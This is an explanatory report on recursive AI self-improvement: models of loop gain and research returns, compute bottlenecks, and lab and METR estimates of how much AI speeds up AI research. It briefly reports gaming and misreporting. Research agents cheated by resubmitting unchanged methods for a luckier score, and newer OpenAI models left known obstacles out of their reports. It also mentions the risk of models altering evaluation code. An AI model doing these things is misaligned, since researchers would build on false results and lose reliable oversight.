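For comparison, 28 researchers with experience in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They covered seven of the ten problems, and on all seven the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average. However, the humans submitted only 30 ideas in total, about four per problem, and couldn't revise them after seeing how they performed. The agents had around 150 scored attempts at each problem, and the best of 150 noisy scores will be partly luck. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct comparison. They do point out that an agent costs about $4 an hour to run, while they paid the researchers $150.

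Agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of those 39, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a better score by luck, which one agent described as "just a lottery".

The difference between the two studies seems to lie mainly in the tasks.

| | Kirgis and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | a publishable answer to an open question | higher scores on known benchmarks |
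| Feedback | long reviews with many criticisms | a score after each attempt |
| Attempts | one paper per question | about 150 methods per problem |
| Final test | the original authors' judgement | an unseen benchmark and simulated conversations |

An agent with a quick and fairly reliable score can make progress despite poor judgement, because it can use the score to see which of its ideas worked. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to judge whether a disappointing result meant that the idea was bad or that the experiment was too small. The standards also differed, since a method can reduce sycophancy without being original enough for NeurIPS.

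Researchers can sometimes turn an open question into a measurable one. For instance, someone could have collected datasets with known changes and scored the second agent's detectors on how many changes they caught. Chen and colleagues suggest that people choose or build the benchmarks, AI agents search for promising methods, and people refine the results. They expect this to be harder for problems that appear only after an AI has worked on something for days, because each attempt would take much longer to evaluate.

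Kirgis and colleagues admit that nobody knows how much of leading AI development requires open-ended research. If most of it consists of improving scores on known measures, agents like Anthropic's could do a large part of it without much originality. The agents' success rates inside the laboratories are relevant, but they combine open-ended research with score improvement.

In an experiment closer to self-improvement, Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its safety training. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions, and the best raised the Opus model's score for good behaviour to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. The experiment was meant to improve the stronger model's behaviour, not its capabilities, so it isn't evidence that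 a model can design a more intelligent successor.

Anthropic's agents also had others' work to draw on. They began with a survey of published research and could read one another's results on a shared forum. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the share of the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3% to 17.1%. In a separate comparison, removing the survey reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the differences could be due to chance, but they fit Chollet's view that researchers depend on a community and its accumulated knowledge. Most of the agents' community, though, was copies of the same model.

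## When does a self-improvement loop sustain itself, and when does it fade?

AI agents can already find useful training methods when they have a score to improve. Whether these gains build on one another depends on how much each one contributes to the next. The loop fades if each improvement leads to a smaller one, but if each leads to another at least as large, progress continues without outside help until something else limits it.

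### Adding up the doublings

Suppose people make an AI system twice as capable, and the better system then helps to build its successor. The loop gain, k, is the number of further doublings that result from one doubling in the previous generation. If k is 0.5, the first doubling leads to half a doubling (a gain of about 41%), then a quarter of a doubling, and so on. The total number of doublings is

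1 + k + k² + k³ + ...

When k is below 1, this adds up to 1/(1 − k). When k is 1 or more, the total has no limit.

| Loop gain (k) | Total doublings | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2-fold |
| 0.5 | 2 | 4-fold |
| 0.8 | 5 | 32-fold |
| 0.9 | 10 | about 1,000-fold |
| 0.95 | 20 | about 1 million-fold |
| 1 or more | no limit | no limit |

Near the threshold, small errors in measuring k matter a lot. If k were measured as 0.95, give or take 0.05, the eventual gain could be anywhere from a thousandfold to unlimited.

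A fading loop can still produce superhuman AI. If a system needs three doublings to outperform the best humans in some domain, one doubling from outside the loop is enough as long as k is above two-thirds. People would also keep adding improvements from outside. With k at 0.5, four doublings from human ideas and new hardware would lead to eight in total.

The series leaves out time. With k at 0.9, the first nine of the ten doublings take 22 generations, or 11 years if each generation lasts six months. Tom Davidson of Forethought has suggested that capabilities could grow a thousandfold in a year, according to Transformer. That is also about ten doublings, so a fading loop could come close only if it produced a new generation every two weeks or so.

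### Research returns

Researchers can't observe k directly, so they try to estimate its parts. One part is research returns, r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is 2, doubling the total research ever done on AI software would make the software four times as efficient. *the ai explosion might never happen* quotes Davidson's version of this definition.

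Research returns describe how hard the field is, whoever does the research. Loop gain also depends on how much better AI adds to research effort. If we count capability in doublings of software efficiency, then roughly

k = r × s,

where s is how many times research effort doubles when software efficiency doubles. If AI does all the research and nothing else is scarce, s is 1, because software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers on the same hardware. In that case k equals r. If people still do so much of the work that s is only 0.5, an r of 1.2 gives a k of 0.6, and the loop fades.

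Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, sets out the equation that many recent models start from, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

rate of increase of A = δ × L^λ × A^(1 − β).

Here A is software efficiency, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β is above zero if ideas get harder to find. The returns to research, r, equal λ/β, so r is 0.5 if λ is 1 and β is 2.

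If AI researchers replace people on a fixed amount of compute, C, then L equals C × A. Substituting this into the equation raises the exponent of A to 1 + λ − β. Growth speeds up if this exponent is above 1, which requires λ to be greater than β, or in other words r to be greater than 1. (Ord uses the letter r for the exponent itself, but the condition is the same.)

The next table shows what the equation implies if λ is 1, AI does all the research, and the first doubling takes six months.

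| Research returns (r) | Time for each doubling, compared with the last | Doublings in three years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | 2.4 |
| 0.8 | 19% longer | 4.4 |
| 1 | the same | 6 |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 9.2 |
| 3.6 | 39% shorter | no limit after 15 months |

In this equation, a fading loop slows down but never quite stops, because the AI researchers keep working. The series in k counts only what follows from one initial improvement. The table also shows that crossing the threshold needn't change much at first. A loop with r at 1.2 is a runaway loop by definition, but its second doubling takes only about three weeks less than its first.

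Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argued from historical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. In related work, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that r would be about 1.2 when AI can first do all AI research, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They started from data on image recognition, where each doubling of research input had coincided with about 1.4 doublings of training efficiency. They raised this figure because more efficient training also produces more capable models, and lowered it because past researchers had a growing supply of compute and because progress may get harder as the easy improvements run out.

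These adjustments are mostly judgement, and the range simply runs from a third of the central estimate to three times it. The range includes values well below 1 and well above 1, so we can't tell from it which kind of loop to expect. Gundlach's experiments suggest that the downward adjustment for compute may be too small.

Ord raises a different problem, which is that A measures efficiency. If A rises a thousandfold, a company can run a thousand times as many AI researchers of the same quality, which he calls a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. He treats such models as something of a lower bound, since the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

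### How long each generation takes

When r is above 1, the equation makes A infinite on a particular date. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this literally. He shows that the infinite result also depends on treating the feedback as continuous, whereas real loops run in steps. For example, if a microphone is 30 metres from a loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach it, so the feedback gets louder in steps of that length. In AI development, a step can last months or years.

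If every generation takes at least one month, at most 60 can occur in five years. The total improvement over those five years is finite as long as each generation adds a finite amount, even if each adds vastly more than the one before.

Ord proves that capability can become infinite in finite time only if generation times shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and capability rises without limit over those generations. Generations that keep halving in length, as in Solomonoff's argument about computer speeds, meet the first condition, and a fixed gain in each would then be enough to meet the second. Generations that take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on fail the first condition because their total length has no limit, and larger gains in capability can't make up for that.

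In practice, something will stop the generation time from shrinking. Ord points out that some feedback loops take seconds, such as an agent redesigning the software around its own model, but that these probably soon run out of improvements unless the model changes. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades.

Suppose each generation doubles capability, the first takes six months, and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. With no minimum time per generation, capability would become infinite after five years. With a minimum of one month, the loop reaches that minimum after 17 generations, a little over four years in. Capability then doubles every month, so growth is exponential again, as it was under human researchers, but much faster. Ord thinks a path like this is quite plausible, with progress eventually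 levelling off at some high ceiling.

His result is correct, but it offers little reassurance about speed, because 12 doublings a year is a 4,096-fold gain. He also notes that if AI made research ten times faster, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress. His result does show that rising growth rates are weak evidence of a coming singularity. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30%, and so on would eventually exceed any exponential, yet stay finite at every point in time.

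Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives delay a similar role. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in an epidemic is the number of people each patient infects. For AI it is

χ × a / σ,

where a is how much an improvement could raise research productivity, χ is the fraction of this benefit that survives testing and deployment, and σ is how much harder the improvement makes further progress. Suppose an improvement could raise productivity by 3%, 60% of the benefit survives, and further progress becomes 1.5% harder. The reproduction number is then 0.6 × 3/1.5 = 1.2. Since this is above 1, improvements amplify from one cycle to the next.

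In the simplest version of Burtsev's model, hiring more people or buying more computers speeds up progress without changing the reproduction number. The delay before an improvement feeds back into research still limits how quickly its effect can grow. If the reproduction number is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect of a small improvement can at most double every six months, however fast the research itself goes.

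Burtsev also shows that a runaway period can end by itself, because progress gets harder as a given approach to AI nears its limits. In several cases he simulated, progress without feedback would reach the threshold for general AI after 24 years and the higher threshold for superintelligence after 96. In one case, the reproduction number rose above 1 only briefly, but the system still reached the thresholds after about 13 and 25 years. In another, it never rose above 1, yet superintelligence arrived 22 years earlier than it would have without feedback. Burtsev chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has yet measured the quantities behind them.

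Measuring one company's loop may also be misleading. Suppose two companies each get back 0.7 of every improvement through their own research and 0.4 through the other's. Either loop would fade by itself, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.1, which is enough to sustain them.

### Can more researchers make up for scarce experiments?

AI researchers need compute for experiments, and a loop that runs on fixed hardware can't add any. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute, which measures how easily one can replace the other. If it is above 1, extra researchers can make up for scarce compute, for example by designing better or smaller experiments. If it is below 1, extra researchers soon have too little compute to work with.

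Suppose that compute stays fixed and that labour and compute start out equally important.

| Elasticity of substitution | Research effort with 100 times the labour | Research effort with a million times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 2 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 10 times | 1,000 times |
| 2 | 30 times | about 250,000 times |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out how this affects a loop in which AI can fully replace human researchers. If the elasticity is above 1, the loop runs away when r is above 1, as before. If it is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research spending has to be above 1, so with a share of one half, r has to be above 2. If it is below 1, the loop runs away only if each discovery makes the next one easier to find. They consider it fairly implausible that discoveries work this way, because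 human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

One study tried to estimate the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in this period. If labour and compute are good substitutes, the laboratories should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The laboratories did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would leave a runaway loop possible.

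Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments a laboratory can run near the scale of its largest models. If compute becomes 10 times cheaper while the largest training run grows 100-fold, a full-size experiment costs 10 times as much. By this measure, experiments became more expensive relative to researchers, but laboratories spent a growing share of their money on them. This suggests that researchers can't substitute for experiments. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. The true value can't be negative in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless they also get extra experiments.

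The two estimates conflict because they make different assumptions about what researchers need, and the data are too poor to show which is right. There are only 27 observations, one for each laboratory and year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of full-size experiments in advance, so the second version can't show how laboratories behave when they can run more of them. The assumption may also be badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

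The second version still describes a real problem for improvements that need large-scale tests, but the number of useful experiments isn't completely fixed. If AI systems doing research became better than people at predicting the results of large training runs from small ones, they could learn more from the same hardware. Neither of Whitfill and Wu's estimates covers this, since people did nearly all the research in their data.

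Tasks that only people can do create a similar ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calculates how high it is when compute is unlimited and the elasticity of substitution between research tasks, σ, is below 1. If AI can do a share α of the tasks, research capacity can't exceed

1/(1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

times what the human staff could achieve alone. With σ at 0.5, automating half of the tasks allows at most a 4-fold gain, while automating 90% allows at most a 100-fold gain and 99% a 10,000-fold gain. A bottleneck can therefore prevent runaway improvement and still leave room for very rapid progress.

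### How strong is the loop now?

Tom Cunningham works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He and eight other researchers, mostly academic economists, tried to estimate the strength of the whole loop from public data. They multiply three factors:

- research returns, r
- how much research effort rises when AI becomes more capable
- how much more capable AI becomes when its software improves.

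Cunningham and colleagues used estimates that software efficiency and research inputs had each grown about threefold a year, which puts r, the return to research, at about 1. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They estimated that doubling either compute or software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a 4.5-point gain also doubles research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

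Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on how much research effort rises as models improve. As a rough check, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. At the earlier date, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers more productive. By 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain, which is about 9% per point, compounded over the 16 points. The paper concludes that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger.

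Their figures imply a k of about 0.56, so each doubling from other sources would lead to about 1.3 more doublings. They think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the true gain were twofold, k would be 0.28. Labour is also just one part of research, so doubling engineers' output doesn't double research effort.

The strongest objection to their conclusion is that it uses an average, while the question is about the latest models. If the whole fourfold gain had come from the last eight of the 16 points, the same method would give about 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues accept that the effect is probably rising and don't rule out a self-sustaining loop in the near future.

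The result also depends heavily on the growth figures. The threefold estimate for software dates from 2024 and covers only pretraining, the main training run. The paper also lists a newer estimate of tenfold a year for the whole development process. Using that figure would make r about 2.1 and lower the threshold from 9% to about 7% per point. But research inputs have probably grown faster recently too, which would bring r back down.

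Even an accurate measurement would describe only the present. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model development more than others, which could cause a "growth spurt" that later stalls. Similarly, AlphaEvolve's work on one kernel could never have saved more than about 5% of Gemini's training time, however much faster the kernel became. They also think AI may get much better at optimising algorithms, where a computer can check the results, without improving as much at other work. The loop could then sustain itself while producing superhuman AI in only a few domains.

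Naam, who had earlier argued that hard problems limit AI, is more sceptical. In September 2026 he estimated that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. If the loop sustains itself at a k of 1, his estimate implies that k is between 0.1 and 0.2 today, so one doubling would lead to at most another quarter of a doubling. He argues that diminishing returns would remain even if AI did all the research. He also cites OpenAI's internal records, in which models reach 80% success without human help only on research tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes.

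Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that more agents wouldn't solve the problem. He accepts that many agents working in parallel can solve problems faster, but finds that the benefit shrinks very quickly on harder problems and may disappear. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* reports that the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also doubt an intelligence explosion is likely, because each unit of AI progress has been costing more.

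Naam's use of the OpenAI records has a weakness, because an AI can contribute to research without being able to work unaided. An agent that gets stuck on half its tasks can still double a researcher's output if the researcher can quickly get it unstuck. In Burtsev's model, too, the loop can be strong while people remain closely involved, as long as AI-generated improvements reach the next system. The records are good evidence that AI can't yet run a research programme alone, but not of how large k is.

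The best evidence against Naam's figure is a METR study of Anthropic from late 2026. Its main finding, quoted in Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, was that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

We can use this to roughly estimate the loop gain, k. Let the old rate of progress be 1 and the new rate be 2. If AI caused 80% of the increase, other sources account for a rate of 1.2, and the loop has to multiply this by 1/(1 − k) to reach 2. That makes k about 0.4, at least twice what Naam's estimate implies but still well below 1. It would be higher if some recent improvements haven't yet fed back into research.

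This estimate is only as reliable as METR's guess, which used Anthropic's own measure of capability. Hyperdimensional reports complaints that Anthropic removed so much from the public version that outsiders can't check the result. Other critics pointed out that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing even faster than its models' capabilities. METR had considered one version of this objection and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration.

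Several forecasters expected superhuman AI sooner after reading the study. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi thought they were right to do so, but worried that some were overreacting. If k were 0.5, a fading loop would make progress twice as fast as it would have been without the loop. Progress would then stay at that speed unless k rose further or people and hardware contributed more.

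## How much of AI research do AI systems do today?

Most of the figures on this question come from OpenAI and Anthropic, which measure their own models' work in different ways. Outsiders can't repeat the measurements, although Anthropic let METR examine some of its internal data in 2026. The figures are still useful because they cover real research at companies that build leading models.

### OpenAI's task records

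OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that its researchers' coding agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The task lengths are also OpenAI's estimates.

The figures behind these averages differ widely between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, gives more of the breakdown.

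| Task | Unaided success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code for running finished models (inference) | 25% |

For OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (September 2026), an AI classifier judged whether each agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. This probably excluded a lot of open-ended research, where people may not know for months whether an idea was any good. OpenAI updated the method for November.

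The average success rates also depend on which tasks researchers give the agents, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose agents succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of inference coding tasks. If researchers request equal numbers of each, the agents succeed 52% of the time. If researchers learn to send four monitoring tasks for every coding task, the rate rises to 68%, although the agents are no better. The average can also understate progress, because people hand over harder work as agents improve.

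An agent that fails half the time can still be useful, but its value rises unevenly as it improves. Suppose a task would take a researcher three hours, and explaining it to an agent and checking the result takes half an hour. If the agent fails, the researcher still has to do the whole task.

| Agent's success rate | Researcher's average time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|
| 23% | 2.8 hours | 6% |
| 46% | 2.1 hours | 29% |
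| 79% | 1.1 hours | 62% |

Doubling the success rate from 23% to 46% therefore saves more than four times as much of the researcher's time. Checking can take longer than this, though. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct. But a hint from a researcher is often enough to help a stuck agent finish the task. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

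In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from company data that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google, though agents can save time even with a much lower success rate.

OpenAI's researchers use AI agents a lot. In October, the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent work a day at list prices, a rate of about $600,000 over 250 working days. The agents' daily working time per researcher rose elevenfold, from 0.5 to 5.7 eight-hour days.

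OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount and, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. This estimate is rough because the question was hypothetical, but the benefit it implies is much smaller than an elevenfold increase in agent work might suggest.

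### Anthropic's figures

In *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Anthropic divides the development of its models into stages. People wrote the code themselves until 2023, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and now delegate hours of work to agents. Claude wrote over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic gives no date for the last stage, which it calls "closing the loop", in which agents would build and train models themselves.

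Anthropic also tests how much its models can speed up code that trains a small AI model. The speed-up has risen from about 3-fold to 52-fold. But this task, like AlphaEvolve's work on kernels, suits AI because a computer can time the code automatically. The size of the speed-up also depends on how slow the original code was.

In September, Anthropic estimated that Claude had "led" 26% of all the company's research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised Claude, and the estimate relied on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

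Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, extrapolated Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027. He thought nearly full automation was plausible by the end of that year, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The extrapolation assumes that the rest of the work will be about as easy to hand over as the first quarter of the work, which seems doubtful because people usually delegate the easiest work first.

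Even with this much help from AI, Anthropic reported in September that it had found no sustained doubling in its staff's pace of progress. Its August risk report had said that AI made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

The estimates have risen since then. The system card (a safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Opus 5.5, from late September, put the speed-up at 1.5-fold or more. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the system card for Haiku 5.5 put it at about 1.7-fold. METR's November study produced a higher estimate, 1.9-fold, because it included models Anthropic had not yet released.

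METR got this figure by comparing how fast scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index rose before and after October 2025. The figure's 95% confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also interviewed about 15 staff and examined data on training, computing and earlier improvements in efficiency. It considered its overall estimate, that the pace had doubled, very uncertain and would not have been surprised if the true pace were 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

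Even if the pace of Anthropic's research exactly doubled, AI might not have caused all of the increase. METR compared Anthropic's progress with its past progress, while Anthropic's August statement compared it with what the company could do without AI. If AI caused 80% of the acceleration, as METR guessed, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI. METR still concluded that the public version of the August report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

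### GPT-6.2 Astra's self-improvement rating

OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement in its system card of 17 November 2026. Astra is the first model with that rating that OpenAI has released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Sol, assessed in the same card, didn't reach that level.

The rating comes from the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for tracking dangerous capabilities. In the 2025 version, a model reaches High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant would have in 2024. The next level, Critical, means fully automated AI research. One sign of it would be a model that produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, and keeps up that pace for several months.

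thezvi quotes the system card's descriptions of five tests:

- The model gets the code and logs from a failed OpenAI experiment and has to find the cause.
- It writes a kernel for an OpenAI chip that gives the same output as an existing one but runs faster.
- It reduces the time needed to train a small language model to a given accuracy.
- It trains an existing language model further to improve it at a particular task, with limited time and compute.
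- It builds machine-learning models for past competitions, and OpenAI compares their predictions with other solutions.

The newsletter describes the result on the third test as "a huge jump", but Astra and Sol scored almost the same on OpenAI's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which measures more general ability. Two models can therefore differ substantially at AI engineering even when their general ability scores are very similar.

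These tests are good evidence that Astra is a capable research engineer, which is roughly what High is supposed to mean. They provide little evidence about whether it could run a research programme, because OpenAI always supplies the problem and usually a clear measure of success.

OpenAI also found that both new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting their work. Researchers who rely on such a report may build on a result that doesn't hold. OpenAI considers worse possibilities too, such as a model altering evaluation code or giving a misleading account of an experiment. Either could affect later models if people missed it.

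### Why more activity may not mean faster progress

Suppose a research project takes ten days. The researcher spends four writing code, four waiting for experiments, and two deciding what to try and interpreting the results. An agent that makes coding eight times faster shortens the project to 6.5 days, so research goes about 1.5 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take six days.

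Discussing its own figures, OpenAI also says that as agents take over more tasks, the tasks they can't do take up a larger share of researchers' time and increasingly determine the pace of research. It expects compute to become a more important limit as other bottlenecks disappear.

Counting code can also be misleading. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that if each line is as useful as before and the code is no wordier, coding agents alone must have more than doubled an Anthropic researcher's output. He says this is his own opinion and that some of his colleagues disagree.

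The assumption about usefulness is hard to accept. In the ten-day example, each project needs the same amount of code, so code per day rises only about 1.5-fold. To merge eight times as much code, people would have to run far more projects at once or write much more code for each. When code takes little effort, they will probably ask for tools and checks they didn't think were worth writing before. Some of these will help, but on average they should be worth less than the code people used to write by hand.

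The number of experiments is also an imperfect measure of how much agents contribute. OpenAI recorded more experiments per active experimenter in August than in any month since it started counting in January 2025. But its supply of compute had also grown significantly, so it can't attribute the whole increase to agents. People may also run experiments that they would once have rejected as unpromising.

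Some of the extra activity clearly helps. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours for researchers whose experiments had failed for technical reasons. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding office hours. Agents had become good at finding the technical faults that used to hold up research.

Researchers' own impressions are less reliable. In a survey by METR (2026), participants reported that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. This difference makes sense if people use AI for many small tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double what they had reported a few months earlier (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR considered the polls very weak evidence, partly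 because faster individuals don't make the whole company faster by the same amount.

A 12-fold gain would also be hard to reconcile with the answers at OpenAI. Someone who believed agents multiplied a team's output by 12 should be willing to give up more than 90% of the team to keep them, rather than 40%. The companies asked different questions, and colleagues contribute ideas that agents can't replace, but the gap is still very large.

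People can be wrong about whether AI helps them at all. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their effect. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to the weight placed on a staff survey because people misjudge how much AI helps them, the sample was small, and it disagreed with how Anthropic had framed the questions.

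A better approach is to look at how quickly the models improve. OpenAI's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, according to iXBT. Epoch AI estimates that the field has gained 14 points a year since late 2024. The comparison isn't exact, since OpenAI's models score higher on OpenAI's version of the index than on Epoch's, but it suggests that progress became only about 17% faster while agents took on many times as much work.

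Agents may be less useful than they look, but there are other possible explanations. An improvement found in August may not reach a released model for months, and OpenAI paused some training during the summer. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without the agents, in which case AI would have contributed a lot even if the rate of progress stayed steady.

Something other than AI could have caused part of the acceleration METR found for Anthropic. The company used to trail OpenAI on Epoch's index, but by November the two companies' best released models were almost level. A company that is catching up can copy methods that have already worked elsewhere. According to Naam, the economists Imas and Garicano also find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but not in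 every other input.

New training methods can also speed up progress without AI doing any research. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But reasoning models can't fully explain METR's result, because the earlier period in METR's comparison already included the first of them.

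METR's index may also cover the kind of work where AI improves fastest, because it uses tasks that a computer or language model can grade. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, Chan and Huamani report METR's warning that improvement on messier tasks could have been slower. AI would have to master these messier tasks before it could take over research.

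ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended removing most of METR's best evidence from the public report as a way to avoid giving competitors "a roadmap" for going faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

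### Who decides what to research?

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Such a system may not succeed reliably, since agents completed only about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks unaided in October. OpenAI's next goal is to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

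Researchers rarely use agents to decide what to work on. In the September report, OpenAI sorted its agents' text by the kind of work it was for, and very little was for high-level planning. This measure understates the importance of planning, which takes fewer words than programming, but OpenAI also says people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

The main ideas still come mostly from people. OpenAI's staff in safety and in post-training, which follows a model's main training run, said that people came up with all the core ideas in their areas for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Staff who worked on the main training run developed some ideas with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that Codex had suggested important ones. So AI now does more than carry out people's plans, but OpenAI gives too little detail to measure how much it contributes to the ideas.

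In *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues found that no publicly known system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. They also found it unclear how much AI is speeding up research. Companies don't systematically report how much of their research AI does, how much compute goes to experiments that AI directs, or how many improvements began as an AI's idea. OpenAI's November report, published after their paper, gives only a partial answer.

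METR, with much better access, similarly found that AI at Anthropic couldn't yet make major advances in the central parts of model training entirely by itself. The shadow evaluations are consistent with this. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* concludes from them that the agents lacked the judgement for such work.

The companies' figures are therefore evidence of self-improvement in the second sense, in which AI helps people build the next AI. Agents also refine their own programs, as the faster training code shows, but they do so within tasks that people set. No published evidence shows what Good had in mind, an AI that builds its successor without people.

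Human control over research priorities could shrink quickly, though. Anthropic's researchers told METR about "signs of life" suggesting that fully autonomous contributions to model training might come soon. One OpenAI researcher still thought he was better than the agents at judging which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all confident that this would last.
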